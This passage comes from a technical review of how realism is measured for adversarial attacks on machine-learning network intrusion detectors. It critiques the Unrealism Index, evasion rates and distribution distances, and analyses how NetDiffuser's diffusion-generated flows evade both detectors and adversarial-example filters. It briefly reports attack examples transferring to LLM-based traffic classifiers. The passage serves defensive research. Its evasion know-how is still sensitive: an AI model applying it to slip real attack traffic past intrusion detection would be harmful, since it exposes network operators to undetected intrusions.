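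Most methods ran in two setups. A targeted attack tries to make the model classify a record as normal, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any misclassification. The evasion rate counts only records that the model classifies as normal, so it excludes cases where an untargeted attack succeeds by making the model mistake one kind of network attack for another. This makes the evasion rates of the two setups hard to compare.

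The table shows selected results, all in percent except the index. The components in the last two columns are PF, the out-of-range rate, and the rate of non-binary values (WSN-DS) or multiple categories (BoT-IoT).

| Attack | WSN-DS: evades | WSN-DS: index | BoT-IoT: evades | BoT-IoT: index | WSN-DS: components | BoT-IoT: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
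| BIM, targeted | 84.59 | 97.16 | 45.43 | 92.46 | 92.69 / 100 / 98.79 | 85.27 / 98.38 / 93.73 |
| FGSM, targeted | 12.51 | 100 | 3.85 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 100 | 63.56 | 23.32 | 24.88 | 92.69 / 0 / 98 | 47.20 / 4.14 / 23.31 |
| Elastic net, targeted | 85.02 | 30.88 | 61.65 | 31.14 | 50.06 / 0 / 42.59 | 49.93 / 0 / 43.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$, targeted | 2 | 65.47 | 0.06 | 67.92 | 98.50 / 0 / 97.92 | 99.80 / 4.03 / 99.94 |
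| ZOO, targeted | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.81 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 1.07 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| BIM, untargeted | 19.77 | 92.39 | 3.83 | 92.68 | 91.38 / 92.90 / 92.90 | 89.93 / 94.05 / 94.05 |
| Boundary, untargeted | 26.89 | 63.75 | 0.98 | 82.44 | 91.25 / 0 / 99.99 | 93.93 / 53.40 / 100 |

PGD's results match BIM's to the last digit on both datasets and in both setups, so this selection omits PGD, and the study effectively compares nine methods. The results probably match because the library's PGD uses no random start by default, and without one PGD is the same procedure as BIM.

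The defaults also account for many of the range violations. The rank feature in WSN-DS runs from 0 to 99 and is scaled to between 0 and 1. Targeted BIM gave it scaled values from −0.3 to 0.57, or about −30 to 56 in the original units. By default, the library lets any one feature change by up to 0.3, so a feature that started at 0 could fall to −0.3. Clipping would have prevented this, as it would have in Merzouk's audit.

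Alatwi and Morisset class the elastic net as a black-box method, meaning one that works without access to the model's internals, but this is wrong because the elastic net needs gradients. They report that black-box attacks outperformed the others, with the elastic net the best of all. Without it, the highest average evasion rate among the black-box attacks is HopSkipJump's 61.66%, slightly below BIM's 65.01%.

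### What the average hides

Targeted HopSkipJump has an index of 63.56 on WSN-DS, even though 98% of its records are void because a binary feature holds something other than 0 or 1. The index is an average, and it is lowered by a score of zero for out-of-range values, since HopSkipJump kept every value in range. An index of 63.56 therefore does not mean that roughly a third of the records are realistic.

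A void record also adds more to the index if it breaks two rules than if it breaks one, even though a detector on a real network would never receive either kind. Among the untargeted attacks on WSN-DS, Boundary scores 63.75 and BIM scores 92.39, yet 99.99% of Boundary's records are void, while up to 7.1% of BIM's could break neither rule.

An attack that makes every record impossible can have nearly the same index as one that breaks neither rule. WSN-DS has 16 features. Suppose an attack sets one flag to 0.5 in every record and changes nothing else. Every record is then impossible, and the index is (6.25 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 35.4. If a second attack alters all 16 features without breaking either rule in any record, its index is 33.3.

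Adding rules makes the dilution worse. NSL-KDD has both binary and categorical features, so an index for it would have four terms. In Merzouk's audit, the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner altered about 14 of the 121 features, and the attack's three violation rates were 99.38%, 100% and 0%. Its index would be about 53, even though none of its records were valid. Scores from datasets with different kinds of features are therefore not comparable, even if the attack and the detector are the same.

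Alatwi and Morisset report every component alongside the index, so readers can look at each one separately. But the components don't show how many records both evade the detector and obey the rules, which is the figure that matters most to a defender. An attack-level score can't provide it, because an attacker needs only those records and can discard the rest.

The published rates do put limits on this figure. Let $E$ be the evasion rate, $V$ the share of void records and $J$ the share that evade without breaking a counted rule, all in percent and all over the same records. Then

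$$\max(0,\; E - V) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(E,\; 100 - V)$$

The lower limit assumes that as many void records as possible evaded detection. For the targeted elastic net on WSN-DS, $E$ is 85.02 and $V$ is 42.59, so at least 42.43% of the records evaded detection without breaking either rule. The detector missed 2% of attack records before they were altered, so at least 40.43% evaded it because of the alteration.

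| Attack on WSN-DS | Index | Evades (%) | Void (%) | Evades and breaks no counted rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, targeted | 97.16 | 84.59 | 100 | 0 |
| Boundary, targeted | 64.44 | 91.79 | 98 | 0 to 2 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 63.56 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Elastic net, targeted | 30.88 | 85.02 | 42.59 | 42.43 to 57.41 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$, targeted | 26.43 | 36.36 | 34.36 | 2 to 36.36 |
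| ZOO, targeted | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 to 1.18 | 0.23 to 1.41 |

BIM's poor score is appropriate, since none of its records would be usable, but the scores at the other end of the scale are misleading. ZOO has the best score in the table because it hardly changed anything, and slightly fewer records evaded detection after its alterations than before. The elastic net scores worse than ZOO or Carlini-Wagner, even though it is the only one of the six attacks certain to have produced many usable records.

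### Altering many features honestly

PF assumes that a realistic attack alters few features. Real traffic often does the opposite. Take four packets sent at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and delay the last one to 5 seconds:

| Feature | Before | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 s | 5 s |
| Packets per second | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Mean gap | 1 s | 1.67 s |
| Longest gap | 1 s | 3 s |
| Spread of the gaps (standard deviation) | 0 s | 0.94 s |
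| Shortest gap | 1 s | 1 s |
| Packets | 4 | 4 |

Delaying one packet changed five of the seven features, so PF is 71%. Editing only the duration in the record instead gives a PF of 14%, but no traffic could produce that record, because three gaps of 1 second don't add up to 5 seconds and four packets in 5 seconds isn't a rate of 1.33. Neither record has a value outside any reasonable range. With three terms, the index is 23.8 for the possible traffic and 4.8 for the impossible record.

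The difference comes from recalculation. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), for instance, lets the attack change the number of packets the server sends back, then recomputes the average packet size as total bytes divided by total packets. An attack that does this has a higher PF than one that changes the packet count but leaves the average wrong.

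The first reason for using PF, that attackers have limited control over features, is sounder. If an attacker can influence only 10 of 16 features, directly or through recalculation, then an attack that alters 12 must include at least two the attacker cannot influence. But applying this reasoning requires knowing which features the attacker can influence, and PF is the same whichever ones an attack alters. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) argues that realism does not depend on how few features an attack alters, and that a proper test has to separate features the attacker controls from those determined by other features or by the protocol.

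*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) counts an example as a violation if the attack altered any feature outside the controllable set. The violation rate is zero by construction because the attack changes only controllable features, and the study reports it only as a check on the code. Even under that restriction, when examples made against one model were tried on language models, the language models misclassified an average of between 39% (NSL-KDD) and 78% (CIC-IDS-2018) of attack records. Changing only controllable features does not guarantee that the features remain consistent with each other. An attacker may control both the duration and the packet count, but a feature-space edit can still make them inconsistent with the packet rate.

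In Alatwi and Morisset's data, a BoT-IoT record could have a minimum above its maximum without raising the violation rates. A WSN-DS record includes whether a node is the head of its cluster and how far it is from that head, so an edit could place a cluster head at some distance from itself. For the elastic net, at least 42.43% of records pass two simple rules, but checking for such contradictions might eliminate many of them.

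The index also has no term for whether an example retains the attack's function, although Alatwi and Morisset insisted in their 2021 review that realistic examples must do so. In a blackhole attack, one of the four attacks in WSN-DS, a sensor node offers to forward its neighbours' data and then drops it. Raising the number of packets the node sent to the base station from zero to an ordinary value would make the record look normal, but the record would then describe a node that forwards data instead of dropping it. This edit changes one of 16 features and breaks no rule, and its index is about 2.

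### Are the most effective attacks the least realistic?

Alatwi and Morisset's averages over the two datasets only partly support their conclusion that the most effective attacks produced the highest percentages of unrealistic examples, while the more realistic attacks performed worst. Targeted BIM fits this pattern, with an evasion rate of 65.01% and an index of 94.81, as does targeted ZOO, with 0.71% and 0.69. But the most effective attack, the targeted elastic net, had an evasion rate of 73.34% and an index of only 31.01, and targeted FGSM had an evasion rate of just 8.18% despite an index of 100, the worst possible.

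Across the study's 20 combinations of method and setup, the rank correlation between average evasion rate and average index is about 0.23. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Counting the identical BIM and PGD results once reduces the correlation to 0.17. Some of this weak correlation is expected, because an attack that barely alters a record can neither evade detection often nor break many rules.

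The evidence supports the claim better if it refers to void records on WSN-DS alone, where four of the five most evasive attacks made at least 98% of their records void. The elastic net was the exception. The claim fails again on BoT-IoT because the elastic net is once more the most evasive attack, and fewer than half its records are void.

The study finds more broadly that no attack respected all the constraints. This is literally true, but the table behind it marks a constraint as violated even if only one record breaks it. Targeted ZOO and targeted HopSkipJump each have four of six possible marks, although on WSN-DS at most 1.18% of ZOO's records are void, compared with 98% of HopSkipJump's.

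Alatwi and Morisset attribute the lower evasion rates on BoT-IoT to the dataset's small share of normal traffic and to the protocol columns. They argue that the attacks switched on several protocols at once, which made the corrupted records easy to detect. The figures for targeted BIM don't fit this second explanation well. The attack evaded detection in 45.43% of cases, and 93.73% of its records had several protocols, so at least 39.16% of all its records had several protocols and still passed as normal.

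Alatwi and Morisset have a second reason for concluding that these attacks are impractical, and the elastic net's success does not weaken it. All the methods make feature-space changes, which an outsider is unlikely to be able to make, and most also require knowledge of the model's internals. These objections would apply equally to an attack with an index of 0, so they do not depend on the index. Alatwi and Morisset still consider unrealistic attacks useful for finding a model's limits.

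### Later work

Later researchers seem to have adopted the argument but not the index. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, cite the 2023 paper for its warning that general techniques produce inconsistent traffic. They then apply FGSM and JSMA to data from a model power grid. They report that FGSM, with a step of 0.45, reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94.64% to 72.03%. That step is nearly half the range of a feature scaled from 0 to 1. They describe their examples as valid and within domain constraints, but report neither the index nor a violation rate.

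One of the index's two inventors also left it out of a later study. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026; the spelling of the name differs) tested eight generic attacks on 15 detection models. Examples from PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best to models other than the one used to generate them, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. All three attacks had average index scores above 92 in the 2023 experiment, but the new study does not measure how many of its successful examples are void. Alatawi describes it as an analysis of feature-level robustness, not of attacks that someone could send as packets, and leaves protocol constraints to future work.

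It does introduce another average, the Robustness Index, which scores the detector instead of the attack:

$$RI = \frac{BA + F_1 - ASR + 1}{3}$$

$BA$ and $F_1$ measure how well the detector classifies a mixture of ordinary and adversarial records, and $ASR$ is the evasion rate. Like the older index, the combined score can be high even when one of its components is poor. Three detectors that each combined several models had an average score of 0.74 out of 1, although between 52% and 60% of adversarial examples got past them. Alatawi advises reading the score together with its components, which is sensible for both indices.

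Two simpler measures avoid the averaging. Grini and colleagues report the share of invalid examples, so a record that breaks three rules counts once. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises traffic from a censor's classifier, reports the share of altered flows that satisfy both its protocol constraints and its limits on what the attack may do. It also counts every invalid flow as a failed evasion. By that rule, targeted HopSkipJump's evasion rate on WSN-DS would fall from 100% to 2%, and targeted BIM's from 84.59% to zero. The elastic net attack's rate would fall from 85.02% to between 42.43% and 57.41%.

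## Measuring distance from real traffic

For example, four genuine flows from one network might last 10, 20, 80 and 90 seconds and contain 10, 20, 80 and 90 packets respectively. An attacker's altered flow contains 90 packets in 10 seconds. All its values are in range, its protocol is TCP, and its totals and averages are correct, so it breaks none of the rules described so far. But it has nine packets per second, while every genuine flow has one.

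No list of rules will cover every odd combination of features. A rule about packet rates, for example, would miss a record with an odd combination of two other features. One dataset discussed below has 78 features, which form 3,003 pairs, and some odd combinations involve three or more features.

Measures of resemblance compare altered records with a reference sample of genuine traffic, so nobody has to think of every fault in advance. They also reflect a defence that a network could use. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, argue that examples breaking a dataset's statistical patterns are detectable as anomalies. An anomaly filter in front of the detector would probably stop the 90-packet flow, even though the flow is possible.

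To interpret a distance, we need to know where it is measured from. Many studies measure from the original malicious record, which may be very different from the traffic the attacker wants to blend into.

### Distance from the original record

Let $\delta_i$ be the change in scaled feature $i$. The four norms from the first section are

$$L_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

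$L_0$ leaves out the size of the changes, so adding a second to a flow counts the same as adding an hour. $L_\infty$ measures only the largest change. $L_1$ gives ten changes of 0.01 the same score as one change of 0.1. $L_2$ gives these different scores (0.03 and 0.1), but it squares each change, so many small edits barely affect it.

None of the norms accounts for how features relate to each other. The example flow in the first section had a smallest packet of 40 bytes and a mean of 100. Raising both by 0.05 of their ranges gives 65 and 150 bytes, which keeps the smallest below the mean. Raising the smallest and lowering the mean by the same amounts gives 65 and 50 bytes, which is impossible. Both edits score 2, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 on the four norms.

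Categorical features also distort $L_2$ distance, and He et al. point out that switching a one-hot category always produces a large, fixed distance. Changing TCP to UDP turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which gives a distance of about 1.41. Stretching a flow from zero to the longest duration in the training data gives a distance of only 1. An attack with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5 could therefore never switch protocols, but it could lengthen the example flow from 10 seconds to 60.

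Studies of other tabular data combine several such measures. *TabAttackBench* (2025) uses four: sparsity (how many features changed), proximity (how close the record is to the original), deviation (how much the altered features differ from their original values) and sensitivity (whether the attack stays within the limits of features that allow only narrow changes). He et al. use "deviation" to mean a departure from the statistical patterns of the whole dataset, so two papers that report low deviation may have measured different things.

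*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adds two sensible precautions. It compares sparsity only within a dataset, because datasets have different numbers of features, and it evaluates an attack's imperceptibility only if the attack succeeds often enough. The second would have excluded ZOO, which had the best Unrealism Index because it hardly changed anything.

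Percentage error also starts from the original. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Packet-Level Adversarial Network Traffic Crafting using Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks*, generated malicious packets byte by byte, using botnet packets from CTU-13. They represented each byte as a vector of 32 numbers, learned from the bytes that tend to occur near it, and scaled the numbers to between 0 and 1. For a packet of $T$ bytes, their mean absolute percentage error is

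$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\lVert \hat{x}_t\rVert_2 - \lVert \hat{y}_t\rVert_2}{\lVert \hat{x}_t\rVert_2}\right|$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ are the vectors for byte $t$ in the original and generated packets.

The formula compares only the lengths of the vectors. For example, if two bytes were represented by (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), replacing one with the other would add no error, because both vectors have length 1. Padding can also lower the average error. Cheng and colleagues fill short packets with zeros up to 300 bytes, so if the generator reproduces the padding of a 100-byte packet, two-thirds of the positions add no error.

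The packets that Cheng and colleagues generated had errors between 17% and 22.81%. When they used one vector for every two bytes instead of one per byte, the error fell to about 12%, and they concluded that the packets were very similar to the malicious originals. But they also note that the two-byte vectors are very close together after scaling, so the lower error may come from the encoding. The error also didn't reflect how well the packets evaded detection. Cheng and colleagues kept some bytes fixed to preserve the malicious features. With one vector per byte, a decision tree caught about 2% of the packets when 20 bytes were fixed and about 99% when 30 were fixed, but the error stayed around 20%.

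Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked detectors for the controller area network, which connects the electronic control units in a car. They measured the aggregate perturbation, which is the largest change in each malicious packet, averaged over all $N$ malicious packets:

$$AP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_i\rVert_\infty$$

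Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered version of packet $x_i$. The signals in a packet run from 0 to 1, so an aggregate perturbation of 0.17 means the largest change to a signal in each packet averaged 17% of the signal's range. DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.17 when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the attack lowered the detection rate by 30.88 percentage points. When the attacker had the training data but not the model, the average perturbation was again 0.17, but the detection rate fell by only 10.44 points.

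Aggregate perturbation leaves out all the smaller changes in a packet, and it doesn't show what the altered signal controls. In one of the study's attacks, the attacker gradually moves a signal to a false value over 25 packets. Some of the altered packets evaded detection because the attack method had moved the signal almost back to the value the car would have sent. Longari and colleagues point out that this is nearly the same as no attack. As the false signal approaches the genuine one, its distance from the original attack grows and its distance from real traffic shrinks, but neither distance shows that the attack has stopped working.

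### How typical is one record?

Three kinds of measure compare a single altered record with genuine ones. To illustrate them, we divide the durations and packet counts of the four genuine flows by 100, which gives (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9). The altered flow is (0.1, 0.9).

The simplest measure is the average distance to the $k$ nearest records in the reference sample:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x - r_{(i)}\rVert_2$$

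where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest. With $k = 1$, the altered flow scores 0.71, while each genuine flow is only 0.14 from its nearest neighbour. This measure has the same trouble with categories as the norms do. It also needs a carefully chosen sample. If the sample includes the original malicious record, the distance to the nearest neighbour can never exceed the distance to that original, so every small alteration will seem typical.

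Density estimation gives a record a high score if many genuine records lie close to it. A common version adds up a bell-shaped curve around each of the $n$ genuine records:

$$\hat{p}(x) \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - r_i\rVert_2^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the curves, and the result depends heavily on it. At $h = 0.1$, the density at the genuine flow (0.1, 0.1) is almost 50 billion times the density at the altered flow, but at $h = 0.5$ it is only 1.7 times as high.

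An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Researchers train it on genuine traffic and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unusual record. Since the two features of the genuine flows are always equal, an autoencoder could store a single number and use it for both. It would reconstruct the genuine flows without error and the altered flow as (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.32. But it would also perfectly reconstruct a flow with 500 packets in 500 seconds, even though that flow is more than five times as long as any in the sample.

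Detection also depends on what the autoencoder reconstructs. Longari and colleagues tested one that reconstructs each packet separately and a larger one, CANdito, that reconstructs windows of 40 packets. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the single-packet autoencoder caught 35% of attack packets on average and CANdito caught 71%. Part of the gap comes from replayed packets, which are genuine but occur at the wrong time. The single-packet autoencoder missed nearly all of these even before the attacker altered them. PLAA, covered in the next section, also uses anomaly scores based on packets.

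He and colleagues combine typicality with success in one figure, the In-Distribution Success Rate:

$$IDSR = \text{success rate} \times (1 - \text{outlier rate})$$

If an attack succeeds with 80% of records and a quarter of those successes are outliers, the rate is 60%. Unlike the Unrealism Index, this rate cannot be good if either component is very poor. But the product equals the share of examples that succeed without being outliers only if the outlier rate is calculated from the successful examples alone. If it is calculated from all the examples, the product could be too low when the outliers are mostly failures, or too high when they are mostly successes.

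They also designed an attack to score well on this measure. It uses a variational autoencoder, which arranges compressed records so that nearby points decode to similar records. The attack changes a record's compressed version until the decoded record fools the classifier. This should keep the result on the "manifold", the region where genuine records cluster. On six public datasets and three types of model, the attack produced far fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD. They caution that the attack depends critically on how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input, and that it needs enough training data.

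For each categorical feature, the decoder picks the most likely value, so it can't produce a flow that is partly TCP and partly UDP. But it estimates the numerical features by regression, and its design doesn't force the total bytes to equal the number of packets times their mean size. A record could therefore be very close to genuine traffic and still break an exact rule.

### Comparing whole samples

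If an attacker sends a thousand copies of one ordinary flow, the traffic as a whole is unusual even though each copy is typical. A researcher can notice this only by comparing the altered records as a group with a group of genuine ones.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that records would have to move to turn one sample into the other, using the cheapest pairing:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\lVert x - y\rVert$$

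where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing records from sample $P$ with records from sample $Q$. For one feature and two samples of equal size, the cheapest pairing is to sort both and match them in order. To turn 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 8, only the last value has to move, by 4. The average over four values is 1.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each sample with similarity between them:

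$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. The kernel $k$ is a similarity score, often $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If the samples come from the same source, records are as similar across samples as within them, so the terms cancel, except for sampling error.

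Two other measures usually compare one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic finds the value at which the two samples differ most in the share of records at or below it:

$$D = \max_t |F_P(t) - F_Q(t)|$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence sorts the values into bins and compares each sample's share in each bin with the average of the two samples:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b p_b\log_2\frac{p_b}{m_b} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b q_b\log_2\frac{q_b}{m_b}, \qquad m_b = \frac{p_b + q_b}{2}$$

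It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for samples with no bin in common. The next table compares the sample 1, 2, 3, 4 with three others, using $\sigma = 1$ for the kernel and one bin for each whole number.

| Second sample | Wasserstein-1 | MMD² | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 80 | 19 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 0.911 | 1 | 1 |

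Moving one value from 8 to 80 raises only the Wasserstein distance. With this kernel, the similarity between 4 and 8 is already almost zero, so moving the value further away makes no difference to MMD. The second sample is therefore the least realistic of the three by Wasserstein distance, while the third is the least realistic by the other measures. Wasserstein distance better suits a researcher worried about a few absurd records, while MMD with a narrow kernel better reflects how many records have moved. The results also depend on the settings. For example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original sample and 5, 6, 7, 8 would be zero if one bin covered every value from 1 to 10.

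Measures that compare one feature at a time also miss unusual combinations of features. Suppose an attacker sends four flows lasting 10, 20, 80 and 90 seconds, with 90, 80, 20 and 10 packets respectively. The durations and the packet counts each match the genuine sample exactly, so both per-feature statistics are zero, but the Wasserstein distance over both scaled features together is 0.70.

A comparison of correlations would also find the fault. For each pair of features $i$ and $j$, a researcher calculates the correlation in both samples and takes the difference:

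$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|r_{ij}^{P} - r_{ij}^{Q}\right|$$

Duration and packet count have a correlation of 1 in the genuine sample and −1 in the altered one, so the difference is 2, the largest possible. But correlations don't depend on the scale of the values, so if the attacker made every genuine flow ten times as long, the difference would be zero.

The most flexible test is to train a classifier to tell genuine records from altered ones, then test it on records not used in training. Performance is usually reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier rates a random altered record as more suspicious than a random genuine one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier can detect differences in combinations of many features, including ones nobody thought to check, but it can also separate the records by a trivial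 fault, such as a packet size of 137.5 bytes. An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the records are alike, since a better classifier might have found a difference.

These comparisons all describe a group of records, and a group can look realistic even if some of its records are impossible. Sampling noise also affects the comparisons, so the distance between two samples of real traffic will rarely be exactly zero.

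### Criteria from synthetic traffic

Researchers who generate artificial traffic for training and testing detectors face a similar problem. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) takes its measures of realism from this field and summarises two earlier works. Halvorsen and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in 2024 and found two common strategies, which are to calculate statistical distances between real and synthetic data, or to train a classifier on one and test it on the other. The second strategy suits synthetic traffic better than adversarial examples, which an attacker has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them.

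In 2022, Schoen and colleagues proposed judging synthetic traffic by whether it follows the distribution of real data (realism), covers its variety (diversity) and does not merely copy it (originality). Originality is a useful criterion here because an attacker who replaced a malicious record with an exact copy of a benign one would get a perfect score for realism, but the record would no longer describe an attack.

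### NetDiffuser

Kumar and colleagues tried to generate adversarial flows that resemble real traffic closely enough to evade both an intrusion detector and a filter for adversarial examples. They used 60,000 records from CIC-IDS2017, a million from CICDDoS2019 (a dataset of denial-of-service attacks launched from many machines at once) and about 258,000 from UNSW-NB15. They removed features such as addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 77, 78 and 39 features respectively. They trained four neural networks as detectors.

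NetDiffuser first looks for features that the attack can alter without disturbing others. It calculates the correlation between every pair of features, groups the strongly correlated ones and selects the rest. This gives 30 features in CIC-IDS2017, 27 in CICDDoS2019 and 16 in UNSW-NB15. The selected features include the size of the smallest packet sent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing it can affect the mean packet size, but consider the link weak enough to ignore. However weak the correlation, though, the smallest packet can't be larger than the mean.

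The second stage uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records by removing it in many small steps. NetDiffuser adds noise to a real record and then uses the model to remove it. Between steps, it nudges the selected features in the direction that fools the detector, using FGSM, PGD or a related gradient method, auto conjugate gradient (ACG). The next denoising step pulls the record back towards the kind of traffic the model learned from.

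To measure realism, Kumar and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein-1 distance and the squared MMD. They do not name the kernel or explain how the Wasserstein distance combines the features. For diversity, they compared correlations and plotted the density of both samples along the direction in which the data varies most. Correlation is a poor measure of diversity because a generator that only copied the shortest and longest of the four genuine flows would preserve their correlation exactly.

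They argue that the adversarial flows are original because each starts from a noisy version of a real flow and so can't duplicate it. Noise makes an exact copy unlikely but doesn't rule out a near copy. Finally, they inspected some of the flows by hand for implausible patterns or abnormal values. The paper does not report how many flows they inspected, how many failed, or the violation rate for any rule.

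The next table compares each gradient method used alone with the same method used inside NetDiffuser. The detector has one hidden layer, except in the last three rows, where it is a two-layer convolutional network.

| Method | Dataset | Wasserstein, alone | Wasserstein, in NetDiffuser | MMD², alone | MMD², in NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | UNSW-NB15 | 0.1519 | 0.0187 | 0.4904 | 0.0043 |
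| FGSM | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.1466 | 0.0182 | 0.5931 | 0.0363 |
| FGSM | CICDDoS2019 | 0.1464 | 0.0291 | 0.6319 | 0.1726 |
| PGD | UNSW-NB15 | 0.1106 | 0.0170 | 0.4055 | 0.0041 |
| PGD | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.1357 | 0.0182 | 0.6528 | 0.0330 |
| PGD | CICDDoS2019 | 0.1300 | 0.0319 | 0.7588 | 0.1231 |
| ACG | UNSW-NB15 | 0.1179 | 0.0141 | 0.2852 | 0.0075 |
| ACG | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.1456 | 0.0142 | 0.4884 | 0.0083 |
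| ACG | CICDDoS2019 | 0.1328 | 0.0309 | 0.3874 | 0.0607 |
| PGD (convolutional) | UNSW-NB15 | 0.0653 | 0.0297 | 0.1603 | 0.0585 |
| PGD (convolutional) | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.0617 | 0.0125 | 0.2554 | 0.0058 |
| PGD (convolutional) | CICDDoS2019 | 0.0366 | 0.1025 | 0.1335 | 0.0964 |

NetDiffuser's flows are much closer to the real sample in nearly every comparison. The exception is the last row, which compares them with PGD's flows against the convolutional network. There, NetDiffuser's flows have the lower MMD, but their Wasserstein distance is nearly three times that of PGD's flows, a gap that Kumar and colleagues describe as slight. A few flows very far from the rest could produce this pattern, as the value of 80 did in the earlier example, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

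The paper is less clear about what the flows are close to. It calls the comparison sample "original" in one place and "clean" in another, without saying how much of it is benign. If the sample consists of the records that the attack started from, a small distance mainly shows that the attack changed little. If it mixes benign and malicious traffic, a flow can score well by resembling other attacks. In either case, the distances don't show that malicious flows came to resemble benign ones.

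The study also does not report the distance between two samples of real traffic, so we can't tell whether 0.0187 is as low as real traffic would score. It does not report running FGSM, PGD or ACG on only the features NetDiffuser selected either, so some of the improvement may come from altering fewer features, not from the diffusion model.

Kumar and colleagues then tested the flows against two filters for adversarial examples. The first, Artifact, comes from image recognition. It measures how much a neural network's output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and estimates the density around the input in the network's last hidden layer. The second, MANDA, was designed for intrusion detection. It compares the detector's prediction with the class suggested by the record's position among known benign and malicious records, and treats a mismatch as suspicious. It also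 checks whether the record is close to the detector's decision boundary.

The next table gives each filter's AUC for attacks on the detector with one hidden layer. A lower AUC means the filter distinguished adversarial flows from clean ones less accurately.

| Method | Dataset | Artifact, method alone | Artifact, in NetDiffuser | MANDA, method alone | MANDA, in NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
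| FGSM | UNSW-NB15 | 0.9985 | 0.5021 | 0.9181 | 0.7579 |
| FGSM | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9902 | 0.5254 | 0.8898 | 0.8579 |
| FGSM | CICDDoS2019 | 0.9410 | 0.6324 | 0.9928 | 0.9221 |
| PGD | UNSW-NB15 | 0.9996 | 0.4770 | 0.9165 | 0.7578 |
| PGD | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9945 | 0.5373 | 0.8991 | 0.8556 |
| PGD | CICDDoS2019 | 0.9155 | 0.6662 | 0.9913 | 0.9347 |
| ACG | UNSW-NB15 | 0.9553 | 0.4656 | 0.9040 | 0.7203 |
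| ACG | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9980 | 0.5259 | 0.9393 | 0.8866 |
| ACG | CICDDoS2019 | 0.9666 | 0.6520 | 0.9912 | 0.9717 |

On UNSW-NB15, Artifact's performance fell from almost perfect separation to chance, while MANDA's fell much less. On CIC-IDS2017, NetDiffuser cut FGSM's Wasserstein distance by a factor of eight, but MANDA's AUC fell by only 0.03. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in AUC as "at least 0.267", but this is close to the largest fall for MANDA. The conclusion correctly uses "up to".

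The difference between the filters probably comes from what they compare. Artifact relies partly on density, and NetDiffuser moves records towards dense regions. MANDA checks whether a record's position conflicts with its predicted class. It should therefore flag a flow that sits among known attacks but is classified as benign, however typical that flow is of traffic in general.

How much resembling real traffic helps an adversarial example evade detection also depends on whether the network has a filter for adversarial records. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the detector with one hidden layer before and after MANDA removed the records it flagged as adversarial.

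| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, filtered | NetDiffuser with FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
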